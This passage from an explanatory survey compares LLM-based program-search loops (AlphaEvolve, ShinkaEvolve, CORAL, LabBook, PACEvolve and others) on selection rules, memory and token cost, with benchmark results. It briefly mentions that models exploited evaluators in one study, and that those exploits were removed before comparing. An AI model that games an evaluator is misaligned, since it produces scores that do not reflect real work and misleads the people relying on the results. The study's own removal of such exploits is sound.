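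Hieu and colleagues claim that SpecEvo matches or beats loops built around a strong model on 176 tasks while cutting API costs by about 50% to 80%. The savings come from three-hour runs on the 47 mathematical, systems and combinatorial tasks. The other 129 tasks require finding an equation that fits some data, and on these they gave every method 500 evaluations and compared accuracy. The savings also depend on model prices, which change often.

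### A single request or a coding agent

In AlphaEvolve the model answers once. It cannot run its code, read the error message and correct the mistake before the evaluator scores the candidate. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, replace the single request with a coding agent that can. They write the usual way of producing a candidate as

Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P))

where P is the set of earlier programs with their scores. Ordinary code does the sampling and the model does the generating. Their own method is

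Vary(P) = Agent(P, K, f)

where K is a collection of reference documents and f is the evaluator. The agent decides which earlier programs to read, what to look up and when to run a test.

Chen and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up attention, the central operation in most language models. The agent worked for seven days without human help, tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions, each of which had to give correct results and be at least as fast as the best so far. The final code was up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source implementation, although some of the differences were within measurement error.

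Testing can show an agent where a program is short of resources, which a model that only reads the program text would have to guess. In one case, measurements showed that one part of the code was running out of registers, the chip's fastest storage, while another part had some to spare. The agent moved a few across, which made one variant of the operation 2.1% faster.

On three other tasks of this type, the agent did about 31% better than the strongest of three conventional loops given the same amount of time. Runs of equal length can still differ in cost, because agents can use many tokens on each candidate. In the circle-packing runs by Ishibashi and colleagues, which also used coding agents, the stronger model without a reviewer used nearly 90,000 tokens per candidate.

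With an agent, the loop also records and controls less. Chen and colleagues' archive holds the 40 saved versions, but the failed attempts remain in the agent's working history, so checking how the agent reached a result requires that history too. The agent also decides how often to run the evaluator, so the designer cannot work out the number of tests from the number of rounds.

### Which programs to start from

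A loop's early candidates give a fair indication of how well it will do. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the median score of a run's first 15 candidates correlated with the best score the run eventually reached. The correlation alone does not show that high early scores cause a high final score, since a well-designed scaffold could produce both.

They therefore changed only the start of the loop. The modified loop first spends part of its token budget on separate requests to improve the starting program. It keeps the 15 best results, leaving out near-duplicates, and then continues as usual with the remaining tokens. Averaged over the twelve scaffolds, this beat both a normal run and a run that used the whole budget on separate requests. The simple rule of switching once the best score from the separate requests levelled off worked well.

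The method also helped three established systems. Starting ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything from the single best early candidate raised their final scores by 2 to 21% at the same total budget. Variety among the starting programs mattered less than quality. When Sakarvadia and colleagues selected for much greater variety, weaker programs entered the set and the final scores fell.

A person can also supply a better starting program. Novikov and colleagues added their own ideas to the starting program for some of their matrix problems and got better results. However, a better starting program makes it harder to tell what the loop contributed. In the cache experiments by Poudel and colleagues, for example, the new starting program already scored almost as well as the final result.

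### How much depends on the model

According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, while AlphaEvolve performs better with better models. The two systems differ in many other ways, so a fairer test is to change only the model.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them still open in August 2026. The research institute Epoch AI released it in September 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. The agent proposes, tests and revises for hours, as in a discovery loop, but the benchmark is not quite one because the checker gives no partial credit.

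| Model | Conjectures resolved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 |

All five models used the same scaffold, tools and offline library of mathematics papers. The only known difference was in how the budget was calculated for Astra. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the scaffold used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's. Astra could therefore spend more than $300, and the tool that reported its remaining budget overstated it. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. They acknowledge that Astra might have worked differently if the tool had reported the correct budget.

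Repeat attempts suggest that the two successes out of 68 were not luck. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again on the same two conjectures, with some changes to the budget and scaffold, and it succeeded in all eight further attempts, each for less than $300. The other four models attempted each conjecture once, and all eight of those attempts failed.

Adamczewski and Bloom report that on another set of open conjectures, adding the extra agent features and the library of papers to a basic agent made no difference to its accuracy. The scaffold seems to have mattered less here than in SpecEvo's comparison.

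A loop's record with one model is therefore a poor guide to its results with the next. The four older or rival models failed in all 272 of their attempts, yet another model reliably solved two of the conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Those proofs did not come from runs under the benchmark's rules, so they do not show how much of the progress came from the model.

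A new model can change the score, but it may also work poorly with a scaffold tuned for its predecessor, since Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the best scaffold depends on the model as well as the task. The exploits can also change, as they did when Oved and colleagues switched models. The model may change even when the configuration doesn't. If an AlphaEvolve user does not name a model, the system assigns the default when it creates the experiment, so a later run could use a different model if Google has changed the default.

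### Do loops with the same model find the same things?

If loops built on the same model tend to produce the same candidates, running several adds less than it appears to. A direct test would compare candidates from different loops that use the same model on the same task. The closest evidence is about candidates within a single run and repeated attempts by one model.

Sakarvadia and colleagues represented each candidate's content as a list of numbers and measured how similar these lists were. Candidates became more alike as a run went on, and were more alike than candidates from separate requests. On a cloud job scheduling task, the average similarity within a run was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Programs for the same task share a lot of routine code, so this figure probably overstates how similar the ideas were.

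Astra's repeated attempts at three conjectures produced twelve valid solutions, which Adamczewski and Bloom compare and sort into seven distinct arguments. The six disproofs of one conjecture used three different arguments, while the two disproofs of another were essentially the same. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this as a first, superficial comparison, and note that mathematicians can disagree about when two proofs are really different.

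## Selecting which candidates to build on

The `select(archive)` step of a discovery loop picks the parent and the examples for the next prompt. Some systems implement it as a single comparison, while others use thousands of lines of code. Either way, it divides the budget between improving the best candidate so far and working on lower-scoring ones that might eventually lead to better ones.

### Independent sampling and Hill Sampling

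Independent sampling has no such line, and nothing to tune:

```
repeat n times:
    candidate = model(task)
    score     = evaluator(run(candidate))
return the candidate with the highest score
```

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) describe a method they call sequential conditioned sampling. The model writes a batch of programs, and a random selection of those that ran without errors goes into the prompt for the next batch. The process can restart from scratch after a few batches. Scores are used only at the end, to pick the best program.

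Hill Sampling does use the scores, but it keeps only one program. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, define it by a short update rule. In round t, the model writes N separate edits of the current program xₜ, which has score rₜ. If y is the best of these edits and s is its score, then

(xₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁) = (y, s) if s ≥ rₜ, and (xₜ, rₜ) otherwise.

The loop forgets all the other edits. An edit that merely equals the current score still replaces the current program, which adds some variety.

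Hill Sampling can get stuck. Suppose the best circle packing so far is the improved grid, which scores 2.5546, and the model then writes a hexagonal layout that scores 2.52. A few rounds of tuning might raise the new layout's score to 2.60, but the loop discards it immediately. A hexagonal layout will appear in a prompt only if a later edit to the grid produces one that already beats 2.5546.

The simplest remedy is to keep the K best programs and pick the parent from them at random. Another is to pick the parent from the whole archive with small probability ε and otherwise use the best program. The rules below are more elaborate ways to keep weaker candidates eligible as parents.

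### Islands, MAP-Elites and tree search

An island model runs several searches side by side with limited contact between them:

1. Every island starts from the same program.
2. Each round takes its parent and its examples from one island only.
3. At fixed intervals, the loop copies some of the best programs to neighbouring islands.

*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system in which a program can leave its home island only once, and the best program on each island never leaves. These rules keep one strong program from taking over all the islands at once.

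MAP-Elites separates programs by type. The designer chooses descriptors, which are measurable features other than the score, and divides their possible values into cells. Each cell holds one program:

```
cell = descriptors(candidate)
if grid[cell] is empty or score > grid[cell].score:
    grid[cell] = candidate
parent = random choice among the filled cells
```

In circle packing, a descriptor could be the number of neighbours a typical circle touches, which is about four in a square grid and up to six in a hexagonal layout. The hexagonal program with 2.52 would then have its own cell and could still become a parent. However, the rule protects only the differences the descriptors measure, so the designer has to guess in advance which differences will matter.

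Tree search treats each program as a node whose children are its edits. The usual rule, called UCT, builds on the program with the highest value of

V(x) + c · √(ln N / n(x))

where V(x) estimates how good x and its descendants are, n(x) counts how often the loop has already built on x, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets how much the loop explores. Suppose that N = 100 and c = 0.05. A program with a value of 2.60 that the loop has used 50 times gets 2.615. One with a value of 2.55 that the loop has used only twice gets 2.626, so the loop picks the weaker program. A variant called PUCT also multiplies the bonus by a prior estimate of how promising each program is.

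### ShinkaEvolve

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an open-source system from Sakana AI, is designed to find good programs with few proposals. It combines islands with three further rules, which choose the parent, filter out near-copies and choose the model.

The parent rule gives program i, with score Fᵢ and Nᵢ children so far, the weight

wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − M)) × 1 / (1 + Nᵢ)

where M is the median score on the island, λ sets how strongly scores matter, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The chance of becoming the parent is proportional to the weight. With λ = 20 and only three programs, the numbers could look like this:

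| Score | Children | Score factor | Novelty factor | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 2.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 2.50 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 42% |

The worst program has the best chance of being selected because the loop has not tried to improve it yet. ShinkaEvolve can also ignore how many children each program has and select by rank, with a setting that ranges from purely random choice to hill climbing.

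The novelty filter runs before the evaluator. An embedding model turns the new program into a list of numbers, and the filter compares it with the lists for the other programs on the island. If the closest match has a similarity above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. The filter uses some tokens to avoid testing near-copies, which makes sense when tests take a lot of time or compute.

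To choose a model for each proposal, ShinkaEvolve uses a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing trials among options whose payoffs are unknown. The algorithm adds a bonus for rarely used options to each model's average reward, much as UCT does for programs. A candidate with score r earns its model a reward of

exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1

where b is the score of the parent or of the starting program, whichever is higher. Failures cost nothing, and large gains count disproportionately: a gain of 1 earns 1.7, and a gain of 2 earns 6.4. The rule thus favours models that occasionally make a big improvement over models that reliably make small ones.

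With these rules, ShinkaEvolve reached its circle-packing score of 2.63598 in 150 proposals.

### Letting the agent decide what to revisit

A designer fixes all of these rules before the run. CORAL, by Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), instead lets coding agents browse earlier attempts, choose which to build on and decide when to submit a candidate. Several agents can work at the same time and read one another's results. The scaffold mostly sends reminders, such as a prompt to reconsider direction when an agent has gone several rounds without progress.

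One test of CORAL was a programming exercise from Anthropic, where the goal is to make a program finish in as few processor cycles as possible. The previous best known result was 1,363 cycles. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenEvolve (an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve) reached 2,740 cycles after 363 evaluations. One CORAL agent reached 1,350 cycles after 56 evaluations, and four agents working together reached 1,103 after 596. On eleven other tasks, a single CORAL agent matched or beat the average scores of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, usually with far fewer evaluations.

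The evaluation counts make the agents look better because they omit any tests an agent runs privately before submitting its code. In the Anthropic exercise, agents ran such tests for 57% of attempts. The comparison on eleven tasks also limited time rather than tokens, so the agents may have used more computation.

The approach also needs a capable model. When Qu and colleagues used the open model MiniMax M2.5, a single agent averaged 2.353 on circle packing, below the 2.5 that a plain five-by-five grid scores. Four agents averaged 2.539.

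Using several agents seems to help partly because they borrow from each other. In the Anthropic exercise, 36% of attempts built on another agent's program, and 17% of these set a new best score, compared with 9% of all attempts. Agents presumably borrow from whoever is ahead, so the higher rate may reflect better starting programs rather than the mixing of ideas. Qu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They compared four cooperating agents with the best of four separate runs on three tasks, and the cooperating agents did better on all three.

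AgentDiscover (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) keeps its history in a database that the agent can query. A single query is enough to apply a classical selection rule. Asking for the best candidate for each idea gives MAP-Elites, and asking for visit counts along each lineage gives tree search. The agent can use, combine or ignore these rules. The paper argues that a stronger model can improve only the candidates if the selection rule is fixed, but can also improve the search if the agent controls it.

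On the same Anthropic exercise, AgentDiscover reached 960 cycles with Claude Opus 5, the lowest count in the paper's comparison of frameworks using that model and budget. This result isn't directly comparable to CORAL's 1,103 cycles because AgentDiscover used a newer model.

Letting the agent choose which candidate to build on makes a run harder to predict. ShinkaEvolve's formula gives each program's chance of selection, but no such formula exists for an agent. AgentDiscover still preserves the lineage, because a server checks and records every submission.

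### Do elaborate rules find better candidates?

Developers usually introduce several new rules at once and test the whole system a few times, which makes it hard to tell which rule helped. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) started from a rule that always edits the best program so far, which is almost the same as Hill Sampling. They then rebuilt OpenEvolve and the tree search of a system called TTT-Discover by adding one component at a time.

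They tested the resulting 30 versions with four models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million model responses. For each of the twelve pairs of model and problem, they compared the best of five runs with an estimate of what the simple rule achieves in five runs, based on a pool of 30 or 100 runs.

No version was reliably better across the twelve combinations. Keeping a larger archive did not significantly help by itself. Occasionally choosing a random parent helped in some combinations and hurt in others. Tree search helped in a few, especially on the Heilbronn problem. Complete versions of OpenEvolve often did worse than the simpler intermediate versions.

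The models were fairly small (3 to 120 billion parameters), so frontier models might make better use of a large archive. Gupta and colleagues also gave every version the same number of candidates, rather than the same number of tokens. This favours OpenEvolve, which uses more tokens per candidate because it puts extra programs in its prompts, so a smaller budget cannot explain its poor results.

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with the two sampling methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. Sequential conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won two, tied two and lost five. The sampling methods took one to three hours per problem because they run in parallel, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of the wins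 and losses could be due to chance.

In a separate test on ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per problem, both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may lose efficiency by editing files instead of rewriting them, or that its strictly sequential search may commit to a poor path early.

Simple sampling also has limits. On the kissing number problem in eleven dimensions, both sampling methods found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. According to Gideoni and colleagues, a model's first answer to this problem often builds a set of spheres from scratch instead of extending a known construction.

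### Hints and formulation

Gideoni and colleagues also tested how expert knowledge in the prompt affects ShinkaEvolve's results on circle packing. The standard prompt states the best known score, suggests placing circles at corners and edges, and recommends particular numerical optimizers. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained almost no expert knowledge.

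This comparison has only six runs, four of which succeeded. Even if hints made no difference, the three runs with hints would all be among the successes one time in five. Beck and colleagues found a more mixed pattern with Hill Sampling. Removing the expert prompt and starting code did not affect their circle-packing results, but removing the starting code for Erdős' minimum overlap problem lowered the score substantially.

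The problem's formulation affected the results more than the search method did. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible bound on a constant from Fourier analysis. The published bound was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482. This further drop was about twenty times as large as the drop under the old formulation.

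### What simplicity costs in proposals

Hill Sampling shows that the simplest loop can slightly beat earlier results on some problems when proposals take little compute. On circle packing, it used the small open model gpt-oss-20b and reached 2.635983 in under five hours on eight GPUs, beating the previous best published score by less than 0.00000001. On the minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, it reached 0.380898, slightly ahead of AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. On a third problem, which compares the sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, it did no better than repeatedly asking for edits to the starting program, and its best score of 1.110 was well below AlphaEvolve's 1.158.

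The circle-packing result took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or 7,168 model responses. ShinkaEvolve needed 150 proposals for nearly the same score, but it used stronger models and expert hints. Beck and colleagues say they aimed for a simple method with a practical running time, not for the fewest responses. When each test takes an hour in a laboratory, running 150 tests may be feasible when running 7,168 is not.

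Some evidence also favours combining several rules. Assumpção and colleagues report that CodeEvolve, which uses both islands and MAP-Elites, found better solutions than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under the same configuration and budget. When they removed components, they found that the results depended on the combination rather than on any single component. The comparison of these three elaborate systems doesn't test whether any of them would beat simple sampling.

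### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Comparisons of loops with independent sampling have usually given both methods the same number of candidates. Oved and colleagues argue that this favors loops, which use more tokens per candidate because their prompts contain the current program and part of the archive. Across the study's 600 runs, OpenEvolve averaged 22,985 tokens per proposal, and AdaEvolve, which used the most, averaged 33,907. An independent sample used between 4,064 and 6,050 tokens, depending on the task.

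At these rates, a run of 200 OpenEvolve proposals uses 200 × 22,985 ≈ 4.6 million tokens. That is enough for about 760 independent samples at 6,050 tokens each, or 1,130 at 4,064. A comparison at 200 candidates each therefore gives independent sampling only about a fifth to a quarter of the loop's tokens.

Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 independent samples per task and compared their best scores with the loops' best scores at equal token cost, after removing evaluator exploits. With GPT-5-mini, the loops beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 combinations of task and method, and trailed it by 1%, within the margin of error, in another. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, the loops won by 23 to 28%. The table gives the loop's score divided by the sampling score, as a range over the three methods. Oved and colleagues did not test every task with every model.

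| Task | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Cloud data transfer | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| Serving language models | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

Oved and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a loop's advantage over sampling depends on the model as well as the task. Results from the first two models suggest that the task decides whether a loop does better than sampling, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the loops went from roughly level with sampling to more than 50% ahead on the cloud task.

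Comparing at equal tokens instead of equal proposals matters less on average than the difference in token use suggests. With GPT-5-mini, the loops' mean advantage was 9% at equal proposals and 7% at equal tokens. By the end of the comparison, independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks. The last doubling of samples added nothing on circle packing and 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem, but 3.6% on the cloud task.

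The comparison favours sampling because it ended while the loops were still improving. Its length depended on how many samples Oved and colleagues had drawn, so it used only about a fifth of the loops' recorded data. The loops' reported margins over sampling are therefore lower bounds. The study covers five tasks and three methods, which Oved and colleagues acknowledge is a narrow base.

Providers usually charge several times more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and many of the extra tokens a loop uses are ones the model reads. The price advantage of independent samples is therefore probably less than sixfold.

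A small percentage can also be a large difference in practice. If a loop that reaches 2.635 on circle packing has a 4% advantage over independent sampling, sampling reaches about 2.534, slightly less than a simple grid of 25 circles with a 26th placed in a gap. A better model can make up most of that difference, as independent sampling reached 2.632 with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gideoni and colleagues' test.

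### Language models against classical optimizers

Some searches don't need a language model. Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent edit the code that trains a small language model. Much of this work amounts to tuning hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate), which conventional algorithms have been able to do for years.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) compared nine methods on this task, giving each 24 hours of computing time on one GPU and repeating every run three times. Some methods could change only 14 settings within ranges the researchers had chosen, while the code-editing agent could change anything in the training script. The score measures prediction error on unseen text, so lower is better. Every method started at about 0.991.

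| Method | Can change | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14 settings | 0.9766 | 13% |
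| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

TPE and CMA-ES are classical algorithms. TPE estimates which settings are typical of good trials and which of bad ones, then tries more of the good kind. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it repeatedly shifts and reshapes toward the settings that worked. The best code-editing agent performed about as well as TPE, since their results differed by only 0.0002, far less than the variation between runs. The comparison counts only training time, not the resources used to run the language model.

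Language models had trouble keeping track of earlier trials. Two versions of LLAMBO, a method in which the model predicts how well settings will do, had access to the full history. Even so, 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, about the same as with random search. The agent that could change only the 14 settings instead stayed too close to where it started, and it finished behind random search.

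Ferreira and colleagues propose Centaur, a hybrid that uses CMA-ES to keep track of the search. On 30% of trials, a language model is given the current state of CMA-ES, the five best results and the 20 most recent ones, and may replace the settings CMA-ES suggested. It nearly always replaces them, and CMA-ES is then updated with the result. With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur had the best average result of all the methods compared. With a model of only 0.8 billion parameters, it matched TPE.

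*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) also found that CMA-ES tuned numerical settings slightly better, on average, than a language model did. CMA-ES found unusual combinations that the model was unlikely to suggest. Both results apply to problems already expressed as a list of numbers, and neither TPE nor CMA-ES can write a new packing algorithm.

### When search earns its cost

Three studies found that building on earlier candidates helped on the Heilbronn problem. Loops had their largest advantage on it in Oved and colleagues' GPT-5-mini runs, and tree search helped in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. In Gideoni and colleagues' test, independent sampling reached only 0.0334, compared with 0.0365 for the sequential version. Oved and colleagues' explanation is that a good program for this problem can be improved through many successive edits. On their other tasks, a fresh attempt was often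 almost as good as an edit, at least with GPT-5-mini.

Before choosing a selection rule, a designer can test whether a task benefits from search by drawing independent samples until the best score levels off, then trying some edits of the best sample. It does if the edits raise the score and further samples don't.

The cost of testing also affects the comparison. Suppose that testing one candidate costs as much as 100,000 tokens. Including the test, an OpenEvolve proposal then costs the equivalent of about 123,000 tokens and an independent sample 104,000 to 106,000. The budget for 200 proposals therefore covers only about 235 samples, instead of the 760 or more it would cover without testing costs. When tests are this expensive, comparing equal numbers of candidates is close to fair, and rules that save tests, such as ShinkaEvolve's novelty filter, are more useful.

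None of this identifies the best rule for a new problem. Gupta and colleagues therefore started runs with several rules at once, stopped those with weak early scores, and gave their remaining budget to the others. With the same total budget, this did better than committing to one rule at random or running all of them to the end.

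## Keeping a memory over a long run

A frozen model retains nothing between calls, so the prompt has to include any information it needs from earlier rounds. Early on, the scaffold can include everything, but this soon becomes impractical. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) kept every program and test result from its runs. After 50 rounds, these records took up between 460 and 1,450 kilobytes, depending on the task. At roughly four bytes per token, the largest comes to more than 350,000 tokens, well past the 200,000 at which Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve's edits get worse.

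The scaffold has to store information outside the model and choose what goes into each prompt. Selecting a parent program carries some information forward, but it leaves out much of what earlier rounds revealed, such as why an attempt crashed or that several approaches levelled off at the same score.

### Forms of memory

| Form | What it holds | Who writes it | How later rounds get it | How it can fail |
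|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived programs | Code and scores | The loop's software | A selection rule picks a few | The reasons for a failure are missing |
| Written lessons | Short conclusions in ordinary language | The model | Usually in every prompt | A wrong lesson misleads later rounds |
| Skill library | Small programs to reuse | The model | Search by description | A faulty program passes a weak check |
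| Record of experiments | Every program and its full test result | The loop's software | The agent looks up particular rounds | The agent doesn't look up the right one |
| Human knowledge | Advice from papers and experts | People, or a model summarizing papers | Search by similarity | The advice narrows the search |
| Memory from other tasks | General strategies | The model | Search by similarity | The strategy doesn't suit the new task |

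Voyager, a 2023 agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, had an early skill library. When Voyager completed a task, such as making a tool, it saved its program with a short description. For a new task, it retrieved the programs with the most similar descriptions and could call them, so it built complicated skills from simple ones without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 also judged whether each task was complete, so a wrong judgement could put a faulty program in the library.

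Voyager could take its library of programs into a newly generated world. Other systems carry advice, rather than programs, from one task to the next. ReasoningBank, for example, extracts strategies from successes and failures and retrieves them for later tasks. Reusing lessons across tasks is riskier than reusing them within one run, where the task and the evaluator stay the same. Advice to avoid a slow optimizer, learned when the evaluator stopped programs after ten seconds, may be wrong when the evaluator allows ten minutes.

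### LabBook: short notes and a complete record

LabBook combines a complete record of experiments, similar in purpose to AgentDiscover's database, with a short set of notes. One round has four steps.

1. The scaffold gives the agent the task, the latest program and its result, the notes, and the best score so far with the round that produced it.
2. The agent may make up to five queries. It can list all earlier scores, open the program from a particular round, or open that round's full test result.
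3. The agent writes a complete new program and a new version of the notes.
4. The evaluator tests the program, and the scaffold adds it to the record.

After 50 rounds, the notes took up between 1.4 and 4.9 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of the size of the record.

To find out which part helps, Yuan and colleagues ran six versions on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for 30 rounds on each of nine tasks. They divided each score by the best score any version reached on that task and averaged the results.

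| What the model can use | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and retrieval (LabBook) | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Retrieval without notes | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| The full history in every prompt | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Notes and the best program so far | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Notes without retrieval | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| Nothing (independent sampling) | 0.873 | $0.118 |

Removing retrieval lowered the average by about 9%, and removing the notes lowered it by about 2%, so most of the benefit came from access to exact programs and results rather than from the agent's own summary of them. Including the full history more than doubled the cost and produced worse results than letting the agent look things up. Yuan and colleagues do not state how many runs each figure averages, so the small effect of the notes could be due to chance.

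They also compared LabBook with three evolutionary loops on 49 problems from Frontier-CS, a benchmark of programming problems that gives partial credit. With DeepSeek, they report that LabBook scored 6.1 points out of 100 higher than AdaEvolve, the best of the three, but it spent $0.46 per problem to AdaEvolve's $0.35. When both were limited to $0.35 per problem, the lead was 2.0 points.

Even that comparison depends on DeepSeek's discount for repeated input. LabBook's queries repeatedly send the same text, and DeepSeek charges only a fiftieth of the normal price for input it has recently processed. At full price, LabBook would have cost about $0.51 per problem in that comparison and AdaEvolve about $0.42. With Qwen 3.6 Flash, whose provider gave no such discount, LabBook still passed AdaEvolve's final score after spending $0.42 per problem, compared with AdaEvolve's $0.82.

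### ASI-Evolve: human knowledge and an analysis step

LabBook's notes are empty when a run begins, whereas *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a store of human knowledge. For a neural network design task, the store held about 150 entries from 100 papers. Each round, the scaffold draws some earlier programs from the archive and retrieves the knowledge entries closest to them in meaning.

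After each test, a separate model call, the analyzer, reads the program and all its logs and writes a short report. The scaffold saves this report with the program for later rounds. The report is most useful when a test produces a lot of output, as training a neural network does, because the score alone shows little about what went wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested both parts on circle packing, with GPT-5-mini and three runs per version. Without the knowledge store, the loop improved slowly at first and then jumped suddenly. Without the analyzer, it started well but then plateaued for a long time, although some runs still reached the top score. Human knowledge seems to help mainly at the start, and analysis later. The results appear only as curves, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

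ASI-Evolve's most striking result is a score of 2.63597 after 17 rounds. The store for this task contained 12 entries that together revealed much of the solution. They included the target score (about 2.635), AlphaEvolve's general method, a suitable numerical optimizer, and a checklist for runs stuck between 2.3 and 2.4.

The selection rule also made a large difference. With the same model but MAP-Elites instead of a UCT-like rule, the system took 79 rounds to reach the same score. Xu and colleagues list 460 rounds for OpenEvolve, but that run used different models, so the difference between 17 and 460 rounds combines the effects of memory, model and selection rule.

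### PACEvolve: choosing what to forget

Most attempts in a long run fail, so a full history consists mostly of failures. According to *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng et al., 2026), this makes a model keep proposing variations on the ideas it has just read, even poor ones. In the paper's experiments, runs that did not find a good solution early were unlikely to find one later.

PACEvolve groups its history by idea. In circle packing, "use a numerical optimizer" would be an idea, and "run it for 1,000 steps from a hexagonal layout" would be an experiment under it. When an idea has too many experiments, the model condenses them into a few findings. When there are too many ideas, the model drops the least promising. The scaffold keeps a permanent list of what it has dropped and checks new proposals against it, because loops can otherwise waste rounds on code they have already tried and deleted.

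PACEvolve also goes back to an earlier point when progress stalls. For a score sₜ that should fall toward a target r, it calculates

Rₜ = (sₜ₋₁ − sₜ) / (sₜ₋₁ − r)

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · Rₜ

where Rₜ is the share of the remaining gap that round t closed, or zero if the score did not improve. The running average mₜ gives more weight to recent rounds, and β sets how slowly older ones fade. With β = 0.9, for example, a run that stops improving when m is 0.05 falls below 0.01 after 16 rounds. Once m drops below a fixed threshold, the loop returns to an earlier state and clears the history since then from the prompt. If several islands are running, it may take over another island's progress instead.

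Yan and colleagues compared PACEvolve with other loops on the task of recovering an oscillator's equation from synthetic data. They ran each method ten times, for 1,000 rounds per run. The results are base-10 logarithms of the error, so a result lower by 1 means a tenfold smaller error.

| Loop | Best run | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeEvolve | −7.26 | −4.97 | −3.99 |
| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
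| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

On average, the one-island version of PACEvolve had about a third of OpenEvolve's error. All the loops used Gemini 2.5 Pro as their main model, so the model cannot explain much of the difference. Token use might, because the comparison fixed the number of rounds but not the number of tokens, and PACEvolve makes extra model calls to sort and summarize ideas.

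A further test added PACEvolve's parts one at a time to a simple loop that appended a summary of every attempt to its prompt. Grouping ideas and pruning weak ones improved the average and best runs, but the worst runs remained poor. Pruning never removes the best idea so far, even if that idea is a dead end. Adding backtracking eliminated the poor runs but made the best ones slightly worse.

### Do hypotheses and predictions help?

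In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tested whether an agent benefits from keeping the kind of records a scientist would. The agent wrote algorithms to find motifs, which are short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. In the full version, the agent wrote down a hypothesis and predicted the score before each test. Afterwards, it compared the prediction with the result and updated its notes on what causes what.

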